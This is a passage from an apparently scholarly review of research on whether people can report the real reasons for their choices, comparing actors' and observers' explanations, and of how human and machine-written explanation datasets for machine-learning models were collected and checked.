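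The experiments show that detail and confidence are poor signs that a stated reason is the real one. The 2005 paper also raises the possibility that, if the two kinds of explanation look the same, confabulation may be normal and truthful reports the exception. The evidence doesn't go that far. A correct memory can sound like a sincere but mistaken one and still be correct. Participants also tend to talk about the face in the photograph they are holding, which could make the two kinds of explanation similar.

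Detection depends heavily on how people attend to their choices. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), and for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for those choices. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can access the process with the right kind of effort. The result is encouraging, but it is more direct evidence about memory than about reasons. A participant can remember which face they chose without knowing what attracted them to it, and a long interview about a choice would probably make that choice easier to remember.

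### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half still receives visual information from the opposite side of the person's view, but can no longer pass it to the other half in the usual way. In most patients, only the left half can produce speech. An experimenter can therefore show the right half a picture that makes the patient do something, then ask the patient why they did it and get an answer produced by the left half.

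In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked the patient, known as P.S., to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The obvious reason for choosing the shovel was the snow, which the half of his brain that controls speech had not seen. In a similar test, a patient got up and left after a written command to walk was shown only to the right half of the brain. When asked why, the patient spoke of going to get a drink.

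Gazzaniga concluded that, in everyone, the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that invents explanations for behaviour that began elsewhere.

These cases are unusually clear because the experimenters know the cause and have good grounds for thinking that the speaker does not. But they come from a handful of patients with long histories of epilepsy, and the most famous evidence is from brief exchanges. Later work has also questioned how completely the surgery divides the mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say where an object had appeared on either side of their view, or point to the place with either hand, but could not compare objects across the two sides. Gazzaniga and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from what the other half makes the body do. P.S.'s explanation of the shovel is inaccurate either way, but the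 dispute makes it less safe to assume that the speaking half always knows nothing of what the other half saw. Applying these findings to people with intact brains needs separate evidence.

### Reports during a task

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that Nisbett and Wilson's participants had failed because the experimenters asked them the wrong kind of question. People can report the information they are attending to, since it is in short-term memory. When asked later about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

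Ericsson and Simon preferred to have people think aloud while they worked. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", which states what is in mind at that moment without any theory about its causes. They held that speaking such thoughts may slow people down but generally does not change the course of their thinking, whereas asking them to explain themselves can. They later called verbal reports "a rich source of data", in a passage that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts with Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism.

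The two positions are closer than they look. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a process or coached them to watch it. They also accepted that people know the intermediate results of their thinking, but distinguished these from the process that produces them. Their example was a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds.

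One participant, a psychology professor, recalled an image of monkeys swinging from trees. The image may have come to mind and even helped, but that does not explain what produced the image. Fewer than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Some had first seen a hint that Maier knew was useless, and all of them credited that hint.

Thinking aloud can therefore provide a good record of what someone considered, but it misses any influence they did not notice. A shopper who thought aloud while choosing stockings would presumably have mentioned the knit but not the stockings' position on the table.

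### The weights behind repeated choices

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes shown in a table. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

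The standard model of such choices gives each attribute *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, for how much the person cares about it, and calculates an option's value from its scores *x*ᵢ:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero. A large home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715. A smaller home that scores 0.5 and 1.0 is worth 0.575, so the renter should take the large one. With 100 choices, a computer can estimate a person's weights from what they chose. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute or counting how many attributes favour each home. Only about 40% of participants used the full formula, although older studies had assumed everyone did.

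After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants also identified their overall method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction for the correlation was much lower, at 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. On average, they predicted that 36% of participants would identify their method correctly, close to the actual figures of 35% and 36%.

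Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. New participants saw all of one original participant's choices and were paid more for reporting that person's weights more accurately. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is evidence of awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's criterion. The design also avoids Smith and Miller's objection, because it estimates the causes of each person's choices from that person's behaviour.

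About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. A more serious limitation is that every influence the studies measured was printed in a table with a label, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The studies did not test whether participants could report an influence they would not have suspected, such as the order of the rows, so the results are compatible with the stocking study.

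The results also do not prove that people introspect. The original participants may have known things about themselves that the observers did not, such as how they had chosen homes in the past. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in traits such as age and background. They describe introspection as the plausible explanation but do not claim to have established it.

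### Self-interpretation and useful rationalization

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory can accommodate both the errors and the advantage over observers. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. This faculty has access only to sensory information, which includes mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds. A renter who silently thinks "that kitchen is awful" has a clue that an observer lacks, but must still interpret it. Carruthers takes confabulation as major evidence for this view, because people who invent a reason usually cannot tell that they are not reporting one.

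Critics reply that people might know most of their decisions directly and fall back on interpretation only when direct knowledge is missing, as it would be for a choice they never made. Carruthers answers that this two-method theory explains little unless it predicts when people use each method. The results on homes and films fit both views, since either inner speech or direct access could explain the advantage. Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to change how people choose in a way they could not predict, for example with a subtle visual cue, and see whether they can report the change.

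In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman asks why people invent reasons for their actions and then come to believe them. Cushman points out that habits, instincts and social norms often guide behaviour well without providing any reasons for it. When people work out what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they convert some of the unspoken information in those habits, instincts and norms into a form they can reason with. Suppose a woman avoids a street at night because her neighbours always did, and decides that she must think it is dangerous. That is not why she avoided it, but the neighbours may have had good cause, and her new belief can help her plan a route or warn a visitor.

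The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that much rationalization instead serves to protect people's view of themselves as competent and moral. A smoker who decides that the dangers of smoking are exaggerated has not extracted a true belief from the habit. Cushman's argument seems strongest for habits and norms that have been tested by experience, and weakest where the truth would be embarrassing. Even where the argument holds, an invented reason can improve later decisions but is still just as inaccurate about the earlier one.

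### When self-reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their responses correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger hits someone, for example, the victim can say accurately why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to do worst when the cause seems too trivial to matter, such as the order or position of objects, or is something that did not happen, such as a friendly greeting.

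Formal training also helps people describe their own choices accurately. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers have some idea of how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators, probably because they learned rules for using them. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that this requires introspection, and suggest checking whether a stockbroker could describe the broker at the next desk just as accurately. In a follow-up to the job-applicant experiment, *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) found that people's reports matched the measured influences when they had to memorise the information, probably because they then used their causal theories to form the judgements as well as to explain them.

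People have a more reliable advantage over observers when the answer depends on private facts. They usually know what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they have reacted to similar things before. A driver who slows down to look for a phone knows that reason, while an onlooker may see only the red light. This knowledge is most reliable soon after the event. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people's explanations become more stereotyped as they forget the details.

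A person's confidence is a much less useful guide. Among the participants who noticed none of the swapped faces, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. In the studies of homes and films, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more reflective or insightful were not reliably more accurate.

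## Comparisons of observers' labels with the actor's own account

If drivers know things about their own braking that onlookers don't, their explanations should differ from the ones onlookers write. Psychologists have compared actors' and observers' explanations since the early 1970s, mostly by sorting them into kinds. More recently, researchers who build language datasets have asked authors and readers to label the same text, which directly measures how often readers get the author's meaning wrong.

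### The kinds of explanation that people give

In the early 1970s, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by their character. A driver would say "I slowed down because the road was icy" but say of another driver, "he slowed down because he's timid". Textbooks came to treat this actor–observer asymmetry as firmly established.

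In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of the actor-observer asymmetry, the idea that people explain their own behaviour more by their situation and other people's more by their character. He found almost no difference on average. Such differences are usually measured by *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Malle's estimates ranged from −0.015 to 0.095, and correcting for unpublished results brought the average to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. It was also larger, at 0.32, in the 20 studies that analysed people's own words instead of using rating scales.

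Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, argued that earlier researchers had sorted explanations into the wrong categories. Their main distinction is between the reasons a person acted on and the background to those reasons, such as personality or upbringing. If a woman doesn't vote, "none of the candidates was trustworthy" could be her reason. "She is lazy" is background, since she presumably didn't think "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Across nine studies, with over 1,300 participants and about 8,000 explanations, they found three consistent differences:

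| Actors more often | Observers more often | *d* (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cite a reason ("none of the candidates was trustworthy") | Cite background ("she is lazy") | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.81) |
| Cite a belief ("the project is due in a week") | Cite a desire ("he wants that promotion") | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.54) |
| State a belief as a fact ("the plants were dry") | Attribute the belief ("she thought the plants were dry") | 0.45 (0.28 to 0.62) |

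A *d* of 0.69 means that a randomly chosen actor would lean towards reasons more than a randomly chosen observer about seven times in ten.

One of the nine studies closely resembles the way annotators label data. Students were recorded describing a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent, and then explained some of the things they had done in it. Strangers listened to 46 of the recordings and explained the same behaviour. For intentional actions, the students gave an average of 1.82 reasons and 0.36 background factors, and the strangers gave 1.46 and 0.62. The strangers also mostly gave reasons, but they gave fewer than the students did, mainly because they mentioned fewer beliefs (an average of 0.54, compared with 0.97). They mentioned slightly more desires than the students did.

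Malle and colleagues suggest that desires are easier to guess than beliefs, because desires follow from general social rules and often show in how a person moves. Beliefs depend on how the situation looked to that person. In one conflict, a woman told a man that she would be staying for two nights. Someone who knew her explained that she had plans with a friend on Saturday morning and thought an extra night would be more convenient. A stranger wrote that she was just letting him know. If dashcam annotators have the same difficulty, their labels will contain too many general goals, such as avoiding a crash, and too few beliefs, such as "I thought the van was about to pull out".

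Instructions can hide part of this difference. In another of the studies, Malle and colleagues told some observers to present the actor in as positive a light as possible. These observers gave an average of 1.81 reasons, compared with 1.04 from observers without the instruction and 1.79 from the actors. They knew no more about the actors than the other observers did, so they must have inferred or invented the extra reasons. The groups had only 14 and 15 members, and the result just missed statistical significance. Still, it suggests that a dataset's designers could get annotators to write labels that sound like an actor's even if the annotators know no more about the actor.

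None of these studies checked whether the observer and the actor named the same reason. Both could cite a belief but disagree completely about which one. The results also don't prove that actors remember their reasons, because citing reasons makes a person look thoughtful. Actors told to make a good impression gave about as many reasons as other actors. This is some evidence that wanting to look good doesn't fully explain the results, but Malle and colleagues leave the question open.

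### Traits that others judge better

Other people judge some of a person's traits better than the person does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would judge themselves best on traits that are hard to see, and that others would do better on traits that people badly want to have or avoid. The study compared 165 volunteers' ratings of themselves with ratings from friends and strangers. Vazire checked the ratings against an IQ test, a group discussion without an appointed leader, and a stressful speech in which volunteers told stern-looking experimenters what they liked and disliked about their own bodies.

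*Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that the volunteers were the best judges of their own anxiety, their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and everyone judged extraversion equally well. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that some people overrated themselves on very desirable traits and others underrated themselves, so their ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Friends were often more generous but still ranked people roughly correctly.

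Later work partly supports this view. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (2018), Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues tested 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds on six abilities. Both the teenagers and their peers could judge the teenagers' creativity and numerical ability, but among the 14-year-olds only the peers could judge verbal intelligence. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances were better than the person being judged at predicting how assertive or talkative that person would be.

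These results concern traits rather than reasons, so they apply to explanations of single actions only by analogy. Reasons are hard to see from outside, which should favour the actor's account, but an observer may be more reliable when the reason is embarrassing. For example, unlike a passenger, a driver who braked late because of a text message has a motive to remember the event differently.

### Sarcasm labelled by authors and readers

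Sarcasm is a convenient test case because it depends on what the author meant, which the author usually knows. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three ordinary tweets of their own. They also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite that tweet without it. One user had described staring into the fridge without choosing anything as a cool way to diet, and explained that the tweet was about indecision, not a real diet.

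For 459 of the tweets, Oprea and Magdy also had three annotators judge whether each tweet was sarcastic, and took the majority answer. The tweets' writers had meant 87 of them sarcastically. The annotators recognised 61 of these and missed 26 (30%). They also labelled 50 tweets sarcastic that were not meant that way, which was 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic. Writers and annotators agreed on 83% of tweets, but sarcasm was so rare that labelling every tweet "not sarcastic" would have matched the writers' answers 81% of the time.

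The F-score is more informative here. It combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that were sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic tweets that were flagged) and runs from 0 to 1. The annotators scored 0.616.

Outside judgement also affected these author labels. Users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets, but only 777 passed the quality checks, in which a linguist discarded tweets whose explanations seemed unclear or unjustified. If some of the discarded tweets were sarcastic but hard for outsiders to follow, including them would have lowered the annotators' score.

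Oprea and Magdy then tested seven automatic detectors against the authors' labels. The best scored 0.364, although the same design had reached 0.874 on an older dataset. They conclude that detectors that do well on older labels fail to recognise what authors intend.

That comparison exaggerates the harm from using observers' labels. The labels in the dataset behind the 0.874 came from hashtags such as #sarcasm, added by the people who posted the tweets, rather than from observers. On a dataset with annotators' labels, the same detector scored 0.712. Scores also depend on the share of sarcastic tweets. A detector that called every tweet sarcastic would score 0.67 on a dataset that was half sarcastic, but only 0.32 on the *iSarcasm* test, where 19% of tweets were sarcastic. It is also unclear from the paper whether the detectors had trained on older data or on the new tweets. The detectors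 were clearly poor at recognising intent, since the best of them hardly beat one that always answers "sarcastic", but it is uncertain how much of this is due to observers' labels.

A companion paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels because it keeps the tweets the same. Oprea and Magdy relabelled 701 tweets, which annotators had labelled without seeing the hashtags, according to whether the author had used a sarcasm hashtag. Annotators had called 217 of the 407 tagged tweets (53%) not sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy then trained four models on each set of labels to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic from the author's earlier tweets alone.

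| Source of labels | Share labelled sarcastic | F-scores of the four models | F-score of always answering "sarcastic" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 27% | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Authors' hashtags | 58% | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.73 |

Oprea and Magdy infer that an author's history predicts what the author intends but not what readers perceive. This is plausible because a habit of sarcasm belongs to the author. But if the scores are for the sarcastic class alone, the last column shows that most of the gap could come from the larger share of sarcastic labels. The test set also had only 62 tweets. The disagreement between hashtags and annotators is much better evidence than the difference in the models' scores, though a hashtag isn't a perfect record of intent, since someone might write "#sarcasm annoys me".

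Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, ran a larger comparison. They asked 188 people to imagine situations involving a friend or colleague named Steve and type a reply to each. In one situation, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they don't own a plant. After finishing all their replies, the writers rated how sarcastic each one was, and 872 other people rated the same replies. The writers judged 31% of the 7,040 replies sarcastic, and the other raters judged 34% sarcastic.

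Jang and Frassinelli trained the same three language models on each set of labels, and the models consistently did better with the outside raters' labels than with the authors' own. According to the theoretical argument, the outside raters' labels should be easier to predict because those raters, like the models, judged each reply from its text. The better results therefore don't show that the outside raters were closer to the truth. Part of the advantage may simply come from having several outsiders rate each reply, since combining their ratings removes some of the random variation that remains in a single author's answer.

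### Emotions and citations

Observers do worse when there are more possible answers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people supplied 729 of their own social media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it neutral. Six annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the annotators matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

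| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These are averages across the emotions, with each group's majority vote as its answer. For individual emotions, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45. The language models did better than the human annotators because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked, at about the same precision. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped. The models also tended to agree with one another more than the human annotators did, yet their majority vote was still far from the authors' answers, which again suggests that voting does not remove errors the voters share.

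Observers did best when the author named the feeling, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few clues. One author introduced a pet dove named Toki and marked the post with love, excitement and optimism, which a reader could easily miss. Other authors marked posts as neutral although the wording seemed emotional. Li and colleagues did not train models on the two sets of labels, so their results measure the labelling error but not its effect on a trained model. The scores also make some of the disagreement look more serious than it is, because choosing "joy" where the author chose "excitement" counts as a mistake.

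Citation labels bear more directly on reasons, because a label for a citation's purpose explains why the author included it. In 2020 David Pride and Petr Knoth published a dataset in which 883 researchers had labelled 11,233 citations from their own papers. Earlier datasets mostly used independent annotators, and Pride and Knoth argued that authors were better placed to explain their own citations. They compared their dataset with two earlier ones, but the datasets covered different papers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who did the labelling. Authors' labels can also mislead, since a researcher who cited a paper to please a reviewer may prefer to call it background.

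### Intentions, causes and matched training

An actor's label is most trustworthy when it records an intention. A tweet is sarcastic only if its author meant it that way, so an author who remembers correctly and answers honestly will usually be right. A driver's account of why they braked is less reliable because it could be a confabulation. The experiment by Nisbett and Bellows suggests that an annotator's agreement would not confirm the driver's account.

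The delay between writing a post and labeling it adds to the problem. Some of the tweets in *iSarcasm* dated back to 2008, and Li and colleagues accepted posts up to a year old. Authors who reread an old post may partly be interpreting it as any other reader would. Li and colleagues kept some author labels that looked doubtful, reasoning that no outsider can check whether a label matches what the author felt.

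No published study appears to have trained matched models separately on observers' and actors' explanations of the same actions. Jang and Frassinelli came closest, but their labels rate how sarcastic a reply was, not why its author wrote it. *iSarcasm* includes authors' explanations of their sarcasm but no readers' explanations. OPeRA, a dataset in which online shoppers gave reasons for their own actions, could supply the actors' explanations for such an experiment.

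Annotators could easily supply the other half by watching recordings of the same actions and writing down likely reasons. Researchers could then train two copies of one model, one on each set. Scoring the copies fairly would be harder. The copy trained on observers' reasons would probably score higher if each were tested on new labels of its own kind, as in the sarcasm experiment, but the other would have the advantage if both were tested on the actors' reasons. An independent standard would have to come from an experiment on the actors. In a driving simulator, for instance, researchers could remove the red light or the slowing car, see which change stopped people from braking, and then check which copy's predictions more often match that cause.

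## How the reasons in training datasets were collected

Most developers who want models to give reasons have paid online workers to write them. They have rarely interviewed the people who acted, let alone run experiments to find out why those people acted. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of written explanations, and people had produced the explanations in more than 90% of them. Researchers use these datasets to give a model extra guidance on a task, to train it to explain its own predictions, and to score its explanations. It matters a great deal for the last two uses whose reasons the dataset contains.

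### The collection records

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) collected explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair was already labelled according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) did the same for multiple-choice questions that need common sense, in a dataset called CoS-E. ERASER (DeYoung et al., 2020) is a benchmark that combines several datasets in which people highlighted the parts of a text that support an answer.

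Three other datasets are about images. VQA-X contains reasons for answers to questions about a picture, ACT-X contains reasons for naming the activity in a photograph, and VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning) contains questions, answers and reasons about film stills. The table also covers three datasets about actions: BDD-X, the dashcam dataset; Frogger, in which players of an arcade game explained their own moves; and Chain of Causation, which the chipmaker NVIDIA built for its driving models.

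| Dataset | Who wrote the reason | What it explains | What the writer knew | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | Online workers | Someone else's label for two sentences | The label | Three reasons per test item; researchers graded 1,000 |
| CoS-E | Online workers | The official answer to a question | The answer | One reason per question; automatic filters |
| ERASER | Online workers, experts and researchers | Labels for texts, some of them the writer's own | Varies | Varies |
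| VQA-X | Online workers | An answer about an image | Probably the answer | One or three reasons per item |
| ACT-X | Online workers | How to tell what a pictured person is doing | The activity | Three reasons per item |
| VCR | Online workers | The writer's own answer about an image | Their own answer | Entry exam; other workers rated about 1 task in 50 |
| BDD-X | Online workers posing as driving instructors | A driver's manoeuvre | The whole video, including what came next | Workers had to know US driving rules |
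| Frogger | The players | Their own latest move | The move they had just made | Players reviewed the transcripts |
| Chain of Causation | Annotators and a language model | A recorded driver's manoeuvre | The manoeuvre, though reasons may cite only earlier events | Human quality checks |

Only VCR and Frogger consist entirely of reasons for the writer's own choices.

### Explaining a label that someone else chose

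Workers on e-SNLI saw two sentences and a label, such as "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and "contradiction". They highlighted the words that seemed essential and then wrote an explanation. For this pair, the worker explained that holding a stick means using your hands. The argument is sound, but the worker had not chosen the label. Like the dashcam annotators, the worker saw the situation (the two sentences) and the action (the label), but not the process that led from one to the other.

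A worker who knows the label will look for reasons that support it, even if the worker could easily have labelled the pair too. In another pair, a woman stands behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second sentence is about a young mother playing with her daughter. The label was "neutral", and the worker explained that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. If the label had been "entailment", a cooperative worker could have written that a woman who stands behind a child's swing is probably the child's mother. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that people readily explain incorrect labels, and is therefore sceptical about using their explanations as a standard of truth.

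Wiegreffe and Marasović make a similar objection. Asking people to explain a label after the fact assumes that they agree with it, and studies of several language tasks have found that they often don't. An explanation from someone who is unsure "may be at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend that the same person choose the label and explain it. Where that is impossible, researchers should at least ask whether the person agrees with the label.

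*e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which replaces the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with a photograph, follows this advice in part. To correct some faulty labels, its developers asked workers to choose a label, highlight the words that led to their decision and explain it. The resulting explanations are actor-reported reasons, but they make up only about 2% of the dataset's 565,000 explanations, and none are in the training set. The rest came from e-SNLI, so their writers had read a caption of the photograph but had not seen the photograph.

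The e-SNLI method is defensible. Anyone can read two sentences and judge whether one contradicts the other, and the quality of an argument for the answer doesn't depend on who chose the label. The worker's explanation is what philosophers call a normative reason, meaning a consideration that supports the answer, and a student could learn from it. Developers make a mistake when they train a model on such explanations and then treat its output as an account of how it reached its own answer.

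### Different questions, different reasons

The wording of the request also affects what people write. CoS-E workers saw the official answer and then the question "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. ACT-X workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…". For a photograph of a woman playing tennis, a good reply might be that she is holding a racket. That explains how an onlooker can recognise tennis, but not why she plays. The prompt suits a system that classifies photographs, but it would be a poor way to collect people's reasons for acting.

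VCR mixes the two kinds of reason in a single item. Workers wrote a question about a film still, answered it and then justified the answer. The justification is an actor-reported reason, because the worker is explaining their own judgement. If the question is why a man is pointing across a restaurant table, the answer is an observer-attributed reason, because the worker is guessing at the man's motives. A model trained on such items learns how people justify their guesses about others.

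ERASER's component datasets differ even more. For one set of film reviews, annotators were told to highlight words that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, and to mark enough of them to make a convincing case. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, annotators judged each claim themselves and selected the sentences that gave them strong reason to believe or reject it. For MultiRC, a reading test, the question writers listed the sentences needed to answer each question, mainly so that the researchers could confirm that one sentence was not enough. Tan objects that a common leaderboard treats all these highlights as the same kind of ground truth.

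Sometimes the collection software prevented people from recording a relevant reason. In e-SNLI, workers who explained a "neutral" label could highlight words only in the second sentence. A sentence pair is often neutral because the first sentence leaves something out, and workers had no way to highlight what was missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the highlights were only a step towards the written explanations, and advise against using them as explanations themselves.

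Tan tried to recover the exact question that each group of researchers had asked, but could not do so for 8 of the 18 papers with free-text explanations, including the one that introduced VQA-X. Researchers choose a specific question because "why does this input have this label?" is too open. Tan notes that a true answer could be that somebody needed the label to train a classifier.

### What annotators are able to explain

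Tan argues more broadly that a person can choose a correct label without being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can describe how the ignition works. Similarly, nearly everyone would say it is wrong to slap a stranger, but many would struggle to explain why in detail.

The problem is worse when the label records what happened, such as whether a medical treatment worked or a post became popular, instead of a human judgement. The annotator may not know what caused the outcome. Wiegreffe and Marasović add lie detection and the prediction of reoffending, which people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. Explanations collected for these tasks would mostly record popular theories about liars and criminals.

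Tan also cites Nisbett and Wilson, and research in which people making admissions decisions used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. Having workers explain their own labels would therefore avoid relying on an observer's guesses, but the workers' explanations could still be false.

Even good explanations leave steps out. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that men appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation only repeats that the men are attending the festival, presumably because the worker saw nothing else to explain. Tan still considers incomplete explanations useful because what people choose to mention reveals what they find important.

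Tan supports these points with selected examples and earlier psychology research, but does not measure how many explanations in any dataset are bad. Camburu and colleagues measured this for e-SNLI by grading 1,000 explanations, and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. By that standard, most of the explanations are adequate arguments for their labels, but the grading did not test whether anyone used those arguments to choose the labels.

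### What agreement checks measure

Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each validation and test pair, which let them compare writers using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences two texts share. The third explanation scored only 22.51 against the other two. Their model's explanations scored almost the same, so they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. A low score could mean that people made the same point in different words or that they had different reasons, and BLEU cannot distinguish the two.

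The workers' explanations agree strongly with the labels. A neural network that read only the explanation, without either sentence, recovered the label 96.83% of the time. This is partly because the instructions asked for explanations that make sense alone, and partly because workers tended to use particular phrasings for particular labels. Camburu and colleagues had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that were close to formulas such as "just because X doesn't mean Y", but later work still found 28 common templates.

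CoS-E needed more basic checks. It has one explanation per question, and the collection software mainly required workers to highlight a word and write at least four words of explanation. Version 1.11 covers 10,962 questions. For 529 of them, the explanation is "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", and for another 522 it is a variant of "this word is the most relevant". Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single worker pasted in the sentence about rivers.

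They also warn that a small pool of writers can make a dataset reflect the habits of a few people, and cite e-SNLI's reported average of 860 explanations per worker. That number is almost certainly a misprint, because with 6,325 workers it would imply 5.4 million explanations, roughly ten times as many as the dataset contains. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) gives the average as 86, which fits the dataset's size.

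Some researchers ask other people to judge each explanation. WinoWhy, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, had five workers judge every reason and kept the 992 of 1,365 that at least four found plausible. VCR gave applicants an exam, reviewed work every 48 hours and removed workers whose ratings were low. These methods are good at removing nonsense but cannot detect a sensible reason that played no part in the decision, because the judges see the same situation and answer as the writer. A strict plausibility vote might also discard a true reason that sounds odd.

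### Machine-written reasons for shoppers' clicks

Paying workers to write reasons is expensive, and recordings of human behaviour often include none, so developers increasingly ask a language model to supply them, as the *XCoT-VLA* team did for driving. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for online shopping. Their data cover 230,965 actions by 3,526 Amazon customers, in 31,865 sessions that ended when the customer bought something or left.

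For each action, Lu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the web page and what the customer did there, along with examples from real shoppers who had thought aloud. Claude then wrote a reason in the first person. If a customer clicked on a filter for products with four stars and up, it might write that the customer wanted comfortable clothing and was therefore looking for high ratings. The reasons were meant to improve prediction, and Lu and colleagues state that they were not meant to reproduce the customers' actual thinking.

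The researchers then trained smaller models to write a reason and predict the next action, and trained the same models without reasons for comparison. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed. The F1 score, the F-score used earlier, measures how well a model predicted whether the session would end in a purchase.

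| Model | Action accuracy without reasons | With reasons | Outcome F1 without reasons | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of these at predicting actions, the reasons raised action accuracy by little more than half a percentage point. Purchase prediction improved more, but from a low starting point. About 14% of sessions ended in a purchase. If the share was the same in the test sessions, always predicting a purchase would have scored about 24%. Without reasons, Qwen scored only slightly higher than that, and the other two models scored lower.

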